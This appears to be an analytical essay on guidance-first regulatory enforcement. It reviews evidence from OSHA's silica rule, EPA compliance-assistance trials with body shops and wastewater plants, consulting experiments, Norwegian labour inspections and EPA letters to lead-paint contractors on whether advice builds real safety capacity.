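# Guidance-first enforcement: does it build safety capacity or cosmetic compliance?

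## What guidance-first enforcement is and how its effects are measured

Guidance-first enforcement introduces a new rule with an opening period, the guidance-first phase, in which the regulator advises and warns firms but rarely or never fines them. Ordinary penalties come later. Regulators of workplace safety, pollution and trucking have all used this approach, and lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and some US states have written similar periods into their laws on artificial intelligence. What firms do with the time is disputed. They may build safety capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools and routines that a firm uses to find and reduce hazards and that last after outside help ends. Or they may settle for cosmetic compliance, meaning policies, forms and job titles that satisfy the rule on paper while the risky work continues as before.

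The US rule on silica dust had a phase of this kind. Silica is a mineral in concrete, brick and stone, and workers who cut or grind these materials breathe in a fine dust that scars the lungs. In March 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, published a rule limiting exposure to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. Construction firms had until June 2017 to comply. OSHA then delayed enforcement until September 23 to train its inspectors and reach more employers, according to *Interim Enforcement Guidance for the Respirable Crystalline Silica in Construction Standard* (Kapust, 2017). For the first thirty days after that date, OSHA offered help instead of citations, its formal notices of violation, to any employer making a good-faith effort to comply. If an employer was making no such effort, inspectors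 would take air samples and might propose a citation, which the national office had to review, according to *Launch of Enforcement of the Respirable Crystalline Silica in Construction Standard* (Galassi, 2017). Full enforcement began on October 23, 2017, nineteen months after OSHA published the rule.

### The parts of a guidance-first phase

The silica phase contained most of the elements that a regulator can include in a guidance-first phase. It began with a notice period, the fifteen months between the rule's publication and the date construction firms first had to comply. It also included compliance assistance, which is free or subsidised help with meeting a rule. This can be as simple as a leaflet. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000) lists workshops, newsletters, plain-English guides and technical visits among the forms that US state environmental agencies had developed by the end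 of the 1990s. A more intensive form is the consultation visit, in which an official comes to the site, usually at the firm's request, and identifies hazards that the firm must correct, but issues no fine.

The thirty days were a penalty-free period, when a duty already applies but the regulator suspends fines. This differs from a notice period, when the duty does not yet apply. OSHA set the end date of the penalty-free period in advance, as US truck regulators did when they introduced electronic driving logs, but a regulator can also leave it open.

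Some phases start separately for each firm, when it is found in violation. Under a cure period, a firm has a fixed time after notice of a violation to correct it and avoid a penalty. Under escalation, a first violation draws a mild response and later ones draw harsher responses. Regulators can also ease the terms for small firms, with later deadlines, lower fines or just better explanations. OSHA chose explanations when it repeated the thirty-day phase for factories and shipyards in June 2018. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Silica Standard Enforcement Begins with Compliance Assistance* (2018), OSHA directed employers to a guide for small entities on dust controls, exposure tests, respirators and medical checks. Small firms still had to meet the same dust limit as large ones.

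### The case for advice first, and the suspicion of it

The usual argument for starting with advice is that many small firms do not understand what a rule requires of them. Rechtschaffen found that US state environmental officials made this argument throughout the 1990s. They said that an owner without specialist staff may not know which requirements apply, and that a workshop for a whole trade reaches more such owners than inspectors can. Delaware's environment secretary added that firms withhold information from an agency they fear. Regulators sometimes need time to learn too, as when OSHA delayed the silica rule to train its inspectors.

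The newer argument for guidance-first enforcement is that it brings firms into compliance faster. In *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025), then acting head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told enforcement staff to begin every case by asking how the firm could comply soonest. He complained that under the older style, staff sometimes demanded more than the law required, and the resulting negotiations dragged on while the violation continued. He also expected open conversation to teach officials what a fix would cost a given plant and, over time, to make firms more willing to report their own problems. He kept immediate formal enforcement for emergencies with significant harm, for knowing and repeated violations, and for firms that withhold records or bar inspectors. His policy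 is harder to defend than thirty days of help with a new dust limit, because it has no end date and covers rules that have applied to firms for decades.

Critics suspect that agencies use advice as cover for enforcing less, and in the 1990s they had some grounds. States were inspecting less while they expanded assistance. According to rough EPA figures that Rechtschaffen cites, state inspections under the main hazardous-waste law fell by half between the 1996 and 1998 fiscal years. In New Mexico, auditors found that more than a third of major air polluters had gone seven years without an inspection. Advice need not reduce inspections, but the two draw on the same staff and budget.

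Former EPA officials raised the same worry about Pritzlaff's memo. Larry Starfield, a former senior official in the enforcement office, told Bogardus (2025), in *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?*, that a plant that keeps polluting needs reliable monitoring, not just another chance to comply. One current employee thought "compliance first" sounded like "compliance only". In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (2025), the former acting deputy administrator Stan Meiburg argued that companies behave differently once they expect the agency to go easy on them. Industry lawyers answered that putting compliance first does not rule out enforcement, and EPA's spokesperson promised further action against repeat offenders. Current figures were scarce because EPA's annual enforcement report was late that year. The spokesperson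 told Bogardus that the administration had concluded as many civil enforcement actions as in the same period a year earlier, but that count doesn't show how firms respond to a softer policy, and on that question both sides were relying on assumptions about how firms think.

### Why firms break rules

In 1984, the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three explanations for why firms violate rules, drawing on interviews with inspectors and officials from federal, Californian and city agencies and with managers at foundries, refineries, trucking firms and nursing homes. Some firms are calculating and break a rule when doing so is profitable. Others think a rule is unreasonable and resist it on principle. Others are incompetent, willing to obey but unaware of what the rule requires or unable to organise themselves to comply. Kagan and Scholz matched calculating firms with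 deterrence, disagreeing firms with negotiation and incompetent firms with education. They warned that their interviews were not a representative sample, so the typology can't be used to estimate how many firms are of each type.

Advice can fix only those violations that come from incompetence. A workshop on silica is useful to a contractor who has never heard that water on the saw blade keeps the dust down. A contractor who knows this but has decided that wet cutting is too slow learns nothing from it. One who thinks the dust limit is absurd might soften if an official listened and explained, or if the agency changed the rule, but that is bargaining, which a leaflet cannot do. Regulators cannot easily tell the three firms apart from outside, and a calculating firm has good reason to plead ignorance as long as ignorance goes unpunished. OSHA's good-faith test was a rough attempt to sort them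 by effort.

For the calculating firm, economists have a formula. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the simplest version, a variant of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. A firm complies if and only if

c ≤ p × D

where c is the cost of complying, p is the probability that an inspector catches the violation, and D is the fine. Take an invented case. Dust control costs a firm $3,000 a year, inspectors catch one violator in fifty each year, and the fine is $15,000. The expected penalty is $300, so the firm does without dust control. To change its mind the regulator must bring p × D up to $3,000, with ten times the inspections, or a fine of $150,000, or some mixture. Firms differ in their costs, so each increase in p × D brings in those whose costs lay just above the old level.

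A penalty-free period sets D to zero. No positive cost then passes the test, however good the advice, so a firm that weighs only costs and penalties will spend nothing until it has to. Advice can still matter to such a firm by lowering c. If a free consultant found a way to control the dust for $250 a year, the firm in the example would comply under the ordinary $300 threat, but not during a penalty-free period.

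Real firms fit the formula loosely. Fines are only part of D. Rechtschaffen also counts lost reputation, lawsuits and closer scrutiny afterwards, and suspending penalties does not remove these. For a firm with few assets, D is limited to what the firm owns. The size of the fine also seems to matter less than the formula predicts. Scholz (1997) noted that safety improves in plants after OSHA penalises them, but that larger penalties bring little extra improvement. This looks more like the result of earlier inattention than of a decision based on the expected penalty.

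### Four things to measure

Silica inspections show what a researcher could measure to find out whether a phase has changed anything. Kapust told inspectors to read the employer's written exposure control plan, which is paperwork. He also told them to interview workers and check whether the water, exhaust systems and respirators were being used properly, which is observed practice. Where an employer had departed from OSHA's list of approved controls, inspectors had to sample the air that workers were breathing. The dust level is an outcome measure, meaning that it measures harm or hazard itself rather than violations or paperwork. A single inspection can't measure persistence, which is whether the controls are still running a year after the adviser has gone.

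Paperwork is poor evidence of safety capacity, because a firm can buy a plan from a consultant and never use it. Sociologists of law have built theories of symbolic compliance around such behaviour. Practice, outcomes and persistence are better evidence, but each is hard to measure. Firms can stage practice for a visitor; Heyes describes plants that set up clean "sanitized areas" to make inspectors less likely to find a problem. Outcomes can be slow or rare. Silica disease usually takes years to appear, which is why inspectors measure dust, and a small firm may go years without an injury whatever its safety practices. Persistence requires a second round of measurement after the programme's budget has run out, but it is the only one of the four that can distinguish a firm that has learned from one whose consultant was doing the work.

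Officials usually have a count of violations, which can be badly wrong. An environmental agency tends to class a polluter as compliant until the agency shows otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant for air pollution actually were. The choice of measure matters even when the data are sound, because the same polluters can look much worse on one measure than on another. An early White House study found 65 percent of industrial sources in violation of air limits, but they were in violation only 11 percent of the time, and their excess emissions equaled 10 percent of the standards.

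A guidance-first phase also distorts violation counts, because recorded violations fall when inspectors stop recording them. Even under full enforcement, citations may not match hazards. Under Kapust's guidance, inspectors did not have to take dust samples for workers whose employer was properly following the approved list. They were also not to cite an employer for exceeding the dust limit if it had installed every feasible control and protected workers with respirators. There is no outside survey to check citation counts against. The US Justice Department surveys crime victims every year, but *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, found no comparable routine data on whether corporations obey the law.

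### Selection effects and random assignment

Even a good outcome measure can mislead if the wrong firms are compared. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, describes a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than those who knew them poorly. This could mean that teaching the rules raises compliance, or that farmers who already cared about complying took more trouble to learn them. Shimshack favors the first explanation because a later study found that US facilities under more complex hazardous-waste rules, which they had not chosen, broke them more often. That finding gives the explanation some support, but complex rules also tend to cost more to obey, so a firm that simply weighed costs and benefits would also break them more often.

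A selection effect is a difference that arises because the firms that seek help already differ from those that do not. Suppose a regulator offers free advice to 200 firms of equal size, and the advice changes nothing at any of them. Half the firms are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers; the other half are careless and have 6. If 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones ask for advice, the 100 advised firms average (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) ÷ 100, or 2.8 injuries, and the other 100 average (20 × 2 + 80 × 6) ÷ 100, or 5.2. The advised firms have 46 percent fewer injuries, but that whole gap existed before they received any advice.

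Random assignment removes the problem. Suppose the regulator has only enough advisers for half of the 100 firms that asked, and tosses a coin for each firm to decide whether it gets advice. Each group of about 50 will contain roughly 40 careful firms and 10 careless ones, so both will average close to 2.8 injuries, and the regulator will see that the advice did nothing. If the advice had worked, the gap between the groups would be roughly its effect. The coin balances the groups even on traits nobody thought to record, such as how much the owner cares. In small trials, though, a few unlucky firms can hide a real effect.

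Regulators seldom choose at random which firms to advise, so most researchers build a comparison group. They find unadvised firms that match the advised ones in size, trade and past injuries, then compare how much each group changed. This accounts for differences that appear in the records, but not for differences in motive. It can also mislead because firms often ask for help, or attract an inspection, just after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

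When inspectors pick the most dangerous sites, selection instead makes inspections look harmful, because the sites they visit have more injuries than the sites they skip. Randomly assigning visits among volunteers measures the effect only on volunteers. It doesn't show what the same visit would do for a firm that never asks for one, which may well be the firm the regulator most wants to reach.

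## What free advice and subsidised consulting change

Advice seems well suited to preventing unintended violations. *Do 'Carrots' Work?* (Stafford, 2011) gives two examples. Officials in New Hampshire found that fewer than half of the state's hazardous-waste generators met the training requirements, and said this was because firms commonly assumed that the safety training OSHA required would count. In Colorado, some facilities kept breaking storage rules because they did not know the rules applied to them. A letter might have corrected either problem. Most compliance assistance deals with harder problems, and agencies seldom learn what it achieves because they would have to withhold it from some firms for a while to find out.

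### A trial with Massachusetts body shops

EPA did leave some auto body shops without help in 2009 and 2010. These shops repair and repaint cars, and they handle solvents, toxic paints and sanding dust that can contain lead and chromium. A new air rule gave existing shops until January 2011 to do all their spraying in booths, train their painters, switch to spray guns that waste less paint, and clean the guns without releasing solvent mist. EPA's New England office wanted to help shops prepare during this notice period, and it also tested whether its help worked.

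EPA's *Information Collection Request for Auto Body Compliance Assessment Pilot Project* (2009) describes a plan to divide several hundred shops in eastern Massachusetts into two groups at random. The treatment group would get a fact sheet on hazardous waste and an invitation to free workshops, mostly about the new air rule. The comparison group would get neither while EPA was measuring, but would be invited to workshops afterward. Because the help would only be delayed, this is a cheap and fairly easy way for a regulator to obtain a control group. The comparison was imperfect because every shop had already received a postcard about the rule.

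EPA staff and contractors then visited a random sample from each group and checked whether waste drums had labels and lids, what condition the exhaust filters were in, and whether the painters had training. EPA expected any early change to show up in waste handling, because the waste rules already applied and most of the air rule did not yet bind anyone.

EPA (2012) found no evidence that its help had affected the trade as a whole in the short term. Differences between treated shops and the others were statistically significant on two measures, but too small to matter in practice. In EPA's *Summary of Site Visit Data* (2015), all the spray technicians had training in 71 percent of treated shops and 73 percent of the others, and all the waste drums had labels in 29 percent of treated shops and 34 percent of the others. Treated shops did better on some items, such as doing all their painting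 inside the booth (88 percent against 78), but there was no general pattern in their favour.

Only 15 percent of the treated shops in the sample had taken part in a workshop or webinar. These shops did better than the rest of the treatment group on five measures. EPA said it could not separate the effect of the workshops from a selection effect, although this is the comparison an agency would normally publish.

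The trial was also small. The smallest steps between EPA's percentages suggest that staff visited some eighty or ninety shops in each group. With samples of that size, chance alone can produce a difference of up to fifteen points in a practice that half of all shops follow. If the workshops had persuaded an extra 20 percent of the shops that attended to label their drums, then with 15 percent attending, the figure for the whole group would have risen by three points, too little to detect. So the trial makes it unlikely that inviting a trade to workshops greatly changes the trade's practices, but it provides hardly any evidence about how a workshop affects those who attend.

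EPA also tested a fuller package over about a year. It offered mailings and workshops to all the target shops in eastern Massachusetts, made advisory visits to some of them, and compared the group with Virginia shops that got little or no outreach. After adjusting for differences between the shops, EPA found the Massachusetts shops ahead on three of seventeen measures and called the overall impact minimal. Chance alone would usually produce about one such difference among seventeen measures, so three is weak evidence of an effect.

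### What owners report by telephone

EPA often relies on telephone surveys to learn how firms behave, and it used the trial to check how reliable those surveys are. Interviewers called random samples of shops, and staff then visited some that had answered and some that had not. The visits would expose wrong answers from the first group and show whether the second group behaved differently.

The telephone results were similar to what the visitors saw on most measures but very different on several. EPA concluded that inaccurate answers were a bigger problem than missing ones. Getting more shops to respond would therefore not have helped much.

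Self-reports are particularly risky in a study of advice because a workshop teaches owners which answer is correct. An owner who has attended one may tell an interviewer that her drums are labelled because she now knows they should be, even though they are not. The advised group's answers would then improve while the comparison group's would not, and useless advice would look effective. EPA did not publish evidence that this happened in Massachusetts, but the risk exists whenever a programme relies on participants' own reports.

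The evidence also usually comes from participants' own reports. For a national campaign running at the same time, EPA planned to give the same questionnaires to up to 5,000 shops that had taken its training or asked for its leaflets and DVDs. To its credit, the agency said in advance that it would treat the answers as anecdotes and not generalise from them.

### Ohio's water polluters

A larger study, *The effect of compliance assistance on pollution discharges and violations* (2026), published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, reached a firmer conclusion. It re-examined data from an assistance programme that federal and state agencies had run for hundreds of facilities that discharge wastewater in Ohio, and had at first judged a success. The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand, which stops a researcher from trying many calculations and keeping the one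 that makes the programme look best. They compared plants that got help with similar plants that did not get it at the same time, because of quirks in the roll-out that had little to do with how either was behaving.

The Ohio study's preferred estimate was a precise zero for both compliance and pollution, meaning that the data are consistent with only a slight effect, if any. This is a much stronger finding than the one from Massachusetts, where the body shop trial detected no effect but could easily have missed a modest one. The Ohio study also measured pollution itself, whereas the body shop trial measured mostly practices. However, the Ohio programme was not randomised, so the study's conclusion depends on the roll-out having been as haphazard as it looked.

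The researchers designed the study to test two views of polluters, similar to Kagan and Scholz's calculating and incompetent firms. Incompetent firms should respond to cheap technical help, and the Ohio plants did not. But that result doesn't show that they were all calculating. A plant with a discharge permit has written limits and files monthly reports, so it has less excuse for ignorance than a body shop facing a new rule. Advisers may have told the plants what they already knew. The researchers warned against concluding that assistance can never work.

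Ohio also introduced the first mandatory online system in the United States for reporting wastewater discharges, with automatic checks on what plants entered. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* compares Ohio plants with others that had no such system, and links the system to more complete reports and lower discharges. Ohio plants also reported more violations than plants in neighbouring Indiana, as one would expect when a system starts catching incomplete forms. The system gave plants feedback but also gave regulators a better view of each plant, so the improvement can't be credited to feedback alone.

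### Visits and violations in hazardous waste

Stafford's study of hazardous waste is more favourable to advice. EPA's ten regional offices give very different amounts of assistance. In 2006 the Midwestern office made 6 advisory visits for every 100,000 facilities it regulated, while the office covering Colorado, Utah and their neighbours made 1,466, mostly to auto service centres. Stafford tested whether, among almost 350,000 firms and other sites that generate hazardous waste, those in regions with more visits broke fewer rules the following year.

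An agency finds a violation only if it inspects, and in 2007 inspectors went to fewer than 4 percent of these sites, probably choosing the ones they suspected. Stafford therefore jointly estimated the chance that a site is inspected and the chance that it is in violation, allowing the two to be related. To separate them, she used the change in a state's total number of inspections between 2006 and 2007. She reasoned that this change would affect inspections but not firms' conduct, because firms would not know about it.

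More advisory visits were associated with fewer violations, both overall and among generators of moderate amounts of waste. Both results were statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that results this strong would appear up to one time in ten if there were no real effect. Large generators showed no improvement. Stafford suggested that they may not need the help or that the help offered may not be useful to them. She also counted the firms that a region reached by any means, including leaflets, and the guides and tools that it produced. Neither count had a detectable link with compliance, though both were noisier than the count of visits.

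The estimated effect seems too large to come from the visits alone. By Stafford's estimate, two extra visits per 1,000 regulated facilities lowered a typical site's chance of violation by 0.7 percentage points, from about 8 percent, which would mean roughly seven fewer violators per 1,000 sites. Advisers might influence firms they don't visit, through neighbours and trade associations, but hardly that much. More likely, regions with busy advisory offices differ from the others in ways the data do not record, and ten regions are too few to separate those differences from the effect of the visits. The direction of the result may still be right, and it fits the idea that small firms gain most, but it is weaker evidence than a trial and covers only one year.

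Stafford found that states with their own assistance programmes inspected the smallest generators less often than states without them, which suggests that some states were using advice as a substitute for enforcement. Federal assistance visits were not associated with fewer inspections.

### Why before-and-after studies look better

The most favourable figures come from programmes with no comparison group. In the 2000s Delaware, Maine and Rhode Island each ran an Environmental Results Program for body shops. The state first inspects a random sample of shops. It then sends every shop a plain-language guide and asks the owner to complete a checklist and certify the result. Afterwards the state inspects a new random sample and compares it with the first. It can also take enforcement action in bad cases.

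EPA's *Evaluation of Three Environmental Results Programs (ERPs)* (2009) combined the states' results. Of 65 indicators, 54 improved, 29 of them by a statistically significant margin, and none got significantly worse. Twenty-nine significant gains are too many to be luck. The selection effect that spoiled the workshop figures in Massachusetts can't explain them either, because the states drew both samples from all eligible shops, whether or not they had returned the checklist.

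The design leaves open whether the programme was the cause, because a before-and-after comparison made while a new rule is being introduced attributes the rule's effects to the advice. Delaware developed its programme along with a new permit for the sector. Rhode Island ran its own alongside the renewal of shop licences, which may have influenced owners more than the guide did. Six Midwestern states ran a similar programme between 2009 and 2013 and chose body shops because the federal air rule affected them, according to *Autobody Initiative* by NEWMOA, an association of north-eastern state waste officials that worked with the states.

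In 2010, about 56 percent of the body shops visited in Massachusetts had emergency procedures in place. A year later, after mailings, workshops and visits, 81 percent did. Without a comparison group, EPA could have reported a gain of 25 points. But in Virginia, where shops had received little or no outreach, the figure rose nearly as much over the same year, from 62 to 83 percent. Part of Virginia's rise may come from a change of visitors, since one person made every visit there in 2010 and other people made them in 2011, but that is another reason to distrust a before-and-after figure on its own.

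Some of the improved indicators were also closer to paperwork than to practice. In Rhode Island, the three worker-safety indicators that clearly improved were whether the shop had a programme for protective equipment, had a programme for shutting off machines during repairs, and had put up the official job safety poster. The pollution benefits that EPA could estimate were small. In Delaware and Maine, better ways of cleaning spray guns may have cut solvent vapour emissions by up to 1.7 tons a year in each state, about 1 percent of a shop's total.

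The programmes were still useful because they gave the states a representative sample of how a whole trade was behaving, which few regulators have. They cost $800 to $2,000 per shop in Delaware and Maine, and less in Rhode Island, which spread the cost over two rounds. These figures leave out some of the staff time. Two of the three states ended the programme because they lacked lasting funds.

### Months of consulting

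The help described so far was no more than a guide, a workshop or perhaps one visit. Development economists have tested much more intensive help, in trials aimed at productivity rather than compliance. The best known, *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues, studied seventeen Indian textile firms near Mumbai that had volunteered for free consulting. An international consulting company spent a month in each plant assessing how far the plant followed 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. In a randomly chosen set of plants, the consultants then stayed four more months to help put the practices in place.

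The plants that got the full five months of consulting raised their use of the practices by about 38 percentage points, and the plants that got only the diagnosis by about 12. Productivity in the fully treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year relative to the others. Bloom and his colleagues concluded that the main obstacle had been information. Owners had not known about some of the practices and had doubted that others would be profitable. Advice worked for these firms, which were incompetent in Kagan and Scholz's sense.

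The Indian consulting cost about $75,000 for each fully treated plant, roughly forty to ninety times what Delaware and Maine spent per shop. Providing it to all of the roughly 1,700 shops in EPA's target group in eastern Massachusetts would have cost almost $130 million. A body shop is a much smaller business than a textile mill and would need less consulting, but the difference in cost explains why agencies print leaflets instead.

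*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) provides rare direct evidence about persistence. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back in 2017, about nine years after the trial began, and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Those plants were still well ahead of the control plants, and firms had copied many of the practices to their other plants, though few had spread from one firm to another. A good part of what the firms had learned was lost when particular people left. The most common explanations for dropped practices were that a manager had left or that the directors lacked time.

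Small firms can gain from a long engagement too. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (2018), Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar followed 432 businesses in the Mexican state of Puebla. They offered 150 randomly chosen firms a year of subsidised consulting at about four hours a week. Only about half accepted, even though the subsidy covered most of the price. Productivity and return on assets still rose in the group offered consulting, and five years later these firms employed about 50 percent more people than the control group. The gains were largest in practices such as marketing, accounts and planning.

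Regulators can't assume that these results apply to safety. Better stock control makes the mill owner money, so the owner has a reason to continue it when nobody is watching. Closing a solvent drum or running a dust extractor mostly benefits workers and neighbours, and is a small daily burden on the owner. The trials in India and Mexico show that outsiders can build lasting routines inside a firm when the firm wants the result. Neither trial was designed to test whether outsiders could do the same for routines the firm would rather skip.

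### Take-up, dose and starting level

EPA offered several explanations for the weak result in Massachusetts. Few shops used the interactive help, many were already doing well, and suppliers may have been teaching them more than the agency was. EPA's own data can be used to check each one roughly.

Workshops can improve a trade by no more than

t × (1 − b)

where t is the share of firms that attend and b is the share of those firms that already follow the practice. In Massachusetts t was 0.15. Nearly every shop already had a spray booth, so with b at 0.98 the most that workshops could have added was 0.3 percentage points. The starting level does account for results like that one. It does not account for the drums. Only about a third of the comparison shops had labels on all their waste drums, which left room for a gain of about ten points if every shop that came to a workshop had gone home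 and labelled them. Volunteers who were tidier than average would have had less to gain, so the true ceiling was lower, but the treated shops finished slightly behind.

Suppliers seem to be part of the explanation. When visitors asked where shops got their information about compliance, more than 80 percent in each group named suppliers and 19 percent named EPA. Around half had heard about the spray rules at a supplier's workshop, against 4 percent or fewer at an EPA workshop. The comparison shops were therefore already getting advice from paint suppliers, and the trial measured what EPA added to it, which was close to nothing. EPA later wondered whether it would have done better to brief the suppliers. That would solve the problem of take-up at little cost, but suppliers probably teach mainly about what they sell. They have a reason to explain spray guns and booths but make no money from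 drum labels, which may be why around 60 percent of the shops had none.

The effect of the amount of help is harder to isolate, because light and intensive programmes differ in many other ways. The Indian trial comes closest, since the consultants gave both groups the same diagnosis but only one group months of further help, and the adoption of new practices differed by a factor of three. Consultation visits of the sort Washington State offers to employers fall somewhere in the wide range between a leaflet and five months of consulting.

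Even a short visit can prompt immediate fixes. EPA's surveyors went to the body shops to collect data, not to teach, but roughly one shop in ten labelled its waste containers while the surveyor was still there, and about as many shut open containers. Shops that had received the fact sheet did this about as often as shops that had not. EPA drew new samples for the 2011 round instead of returning to the same shops, so its data cannot show whether the shops labelled later containers too.

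## Advice compared with inspections and the threat of penalties

The Massachusetts and Ohio studies compared advice with no advice. A regulator planning a guidance-first phase also needs to know what it loses by holding back its inspectors, which only a comparison of advice with enforcement can show. The two always overlap to some extent. An inspector who cites a factory for an unguarded machine usually also explains how to guard it, and advice from an agency that can issue fines carries some threat. An inspection mainly adds an order to fix the problem, with a penalty for firms that do not.

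### Inspections and workshops in Norwegian home care

In 2019, Norway's labour inspectorate took part in a comparison of guidance and inspections in municipal home care, where nurses and care workers face heavy lifting and emotional strain, and sick leave is common. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers first assigned 132 municipalities at random to an inspection, a guidance workshop, an online risk-assessment tool or nothing. Fewer municipalities agreed to take part than the researchers had hoped, so they dropped the online tool and randomly reassigned its municipalities to the other groups. Of the 96 municipalities that took part, 30 were in the inspection group, 31 in the workshop group and 35 in the control group.

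The inspectors gave three weeks' notice and then visited the home-care offices, but not the patients' homes, with a checklist of legal duties on workload, organisation and physical strain. They explained the rules during the visit and afterwards reported each breach and what the service had to do to avoid sanctions. In 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, they found at least one breach serious enough for a formal order.

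In each half-day workshop, two inspectors met managers and staff representatives from five to seven services. The participants had prepared talks on problems in their own workplaces, and the inspectors used the same laws to advise them on those problems.

Three months later, Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022), in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, asked participants to rate usefulness on a five-point scale. The inspections scored 4.06 and the workshops 3.89, too close to tell apart, and both groups said they had learned about as much. Among inspected managers, 97 percent said they had taken or were planning measures to improve the working environment, compared with 78 percent after the workshops and 81 percent in the control group. Managers who had spent half a day with two inspectors at a workshop were therefore no more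 likely to report action than managers whom the inspectorate had left alone.

The difference between inspection and no inspection is barely statistically significant. If the 36 inspected managers had answered as the control group did, 29 of them would have said yes instead of 35, so the difference amounts to about six people. It is also unsurprising, because almost all of the inspected managers were under a legal order to change something. The question counted plans as well as actions, and managers may have told researchers what they thought was expected.

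A follow-up question about what the measures included is more informative. Among managers who reported any measures, 77 percent of the inspected group said they included identifying hazards and assessing risks, compared with 68 percent of the workshop group and 48 percent of the control group. Chance could explain the workshop group's lead over the control group. Plans for managing safety systematically would be better evidence of safety capacity, but the three groups were about equally likely to be developing them.

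Neither intervention had a statistically significant effect on workers' health. Garshol and colleagues used questionnaires from before the interventions and from six and twelve months after, along with eighteen months of doctor-certified sick leave records. An earlier analysis of the same trial also found no effect on working conditions, which makes an effect on health unlikely.

The trial was a weak test of health effects, however. Only 41.9 percent of the employees answered the first questionnaire, and 65.2 percent of those had dropped out by the end. Drop-out did not affect the sick-leave records, but these covered only the 1,202 people who had agreed to share them. Workers in inspected services took an estimated 11 percent fewer days of sick leave for muscle, joint and psychological complaints combined than the control group, with a margin of error from 50 percent fewer to 59 percent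 more. The pandemic also began a few months after the last visits, leaving managers less time to make improvements and putting staff under more strain.

Garshol and colleagues suggest that the rules may also be part of the reason. Noise and dust have numerical limits, and an inspector can see that a guardrail is missing, but there is no numerical limit on how much conflicting responsibility a care worker can bear. An order to comply with such a vague duty can easily lead to a risk assessment and nothing more.

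### Threatening contractors by letter

A regulator can also threaten firms without visiting them. Sanding and scraping old paint can release lead dust, so US law requires contractors to hold a Lead-Safe certificate before they disturb paint in homes, childcare facilities and preschools built before 1978. In California, only about 3 percent of contractors in the relevant trades had a current certificate. EPA could fine a firm up to $40,576 per violation, but it inspected fewer than 0.5 percent of renovation firms a year. Even if every inspection had ended in one maximum fine, a firm's expected penalty (p × D in Heyes's formula) would have been about $200 a year.

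EPA's regional office for California had no money for more inspections, so it let researchers test whether it could make contractors think an inspection was likely. In *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) randomly divided a sample of 25,000 contractors without a current certificate into five groups of 5,000. One group received nothing, and the other four each received a version of a letter on EPA letterhead in early 2023.

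The plain version explained the rule and how to get a certificate, and it mentioned penalties without stressing them. The inspection version added that EPA gives priority to inspecting firms without certificates and that "many of those inspected end up having to pay penalties". A version about business pointed out that Home Depot, a large chain of hardware stores, hires only certified contractors for work on older housing. A version about health described what lead does to children and told contractors that their community depended on them. Short and colleagues then counted the contractors who obtained a certificate within four months:

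| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection risk | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Plain information | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Health | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Business | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| No letter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The letter about inspections did best overall. Its lead came entirely from contractors who had never held a certificate, among whom it clearly beat the plain letter. Contractors whose certificates had lapsed responded equally well to both letters, perhaps because they needed only a reminder. Appeals to profit and conscience did no better than plain information in either group, and usually did worse. Short and her colleagues suspect that some contractors mistook the Home Depot letter for advertising, and that some with lapsed certificates resented the suggestion that they were poisoning children.

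The results also support sending information. The plain letter produced 189 more certificates than no letter, and the warning about inspections added only 38 to that. But the plain letter also carried a threat, because it came from the enforcement agency, mentioned penalties, and showed contractors who had thought EPA didn't know about them that it had their addresses. The experiment did not include a letter without any threat, so it cannot show how much of the 189 was due to information and how much to worry.

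A certificate also doesn't show that a contractor follows lead-safe practices. Contractors get one by filling in an online application, attesting that their employees have the right training and promising to put a trained renovator on every job that involves lead paint. Nobody visits a site. The rule also requires contractors to contain the dust, clean up properly and test that the place is clean, but the researchers measured none of this. Some new certificate holders may have trained their crews and bought plastic sheeting, while others may only have filled in the form. Certification is a paperwork measure, one of the four kinds of measurement that the silica inspections illustrated.

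Completing an online form is also much easier than changing daily habits, which may be why these letters worked when EPA's mailings to body shops seemed not to. Sample size also matters, because with 5,000 contractors in each group, Short and colleagues could detect a change of one percentage point, while the body shop trial could have missed a change of ten points. Even after the most effective letter, more than 95 percent of contractors had no certificate, although some of them probably did no work that the rule covers.

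### Consultation and injuries in Washington State

The best case for advice comes from injury records. Washington State runs both its safety inspectorate and the insurance scheme that pays injured workers, so its researchers can track a firm's claims after an official visits. They have done this nearly every year since 2002, for inspections and consultation visits. They count only claims serious enough to bring compensation, from firms with a single location, at least five full-time workers and no visit in the previous two years. They adjust for each firm's size and earlier claims.

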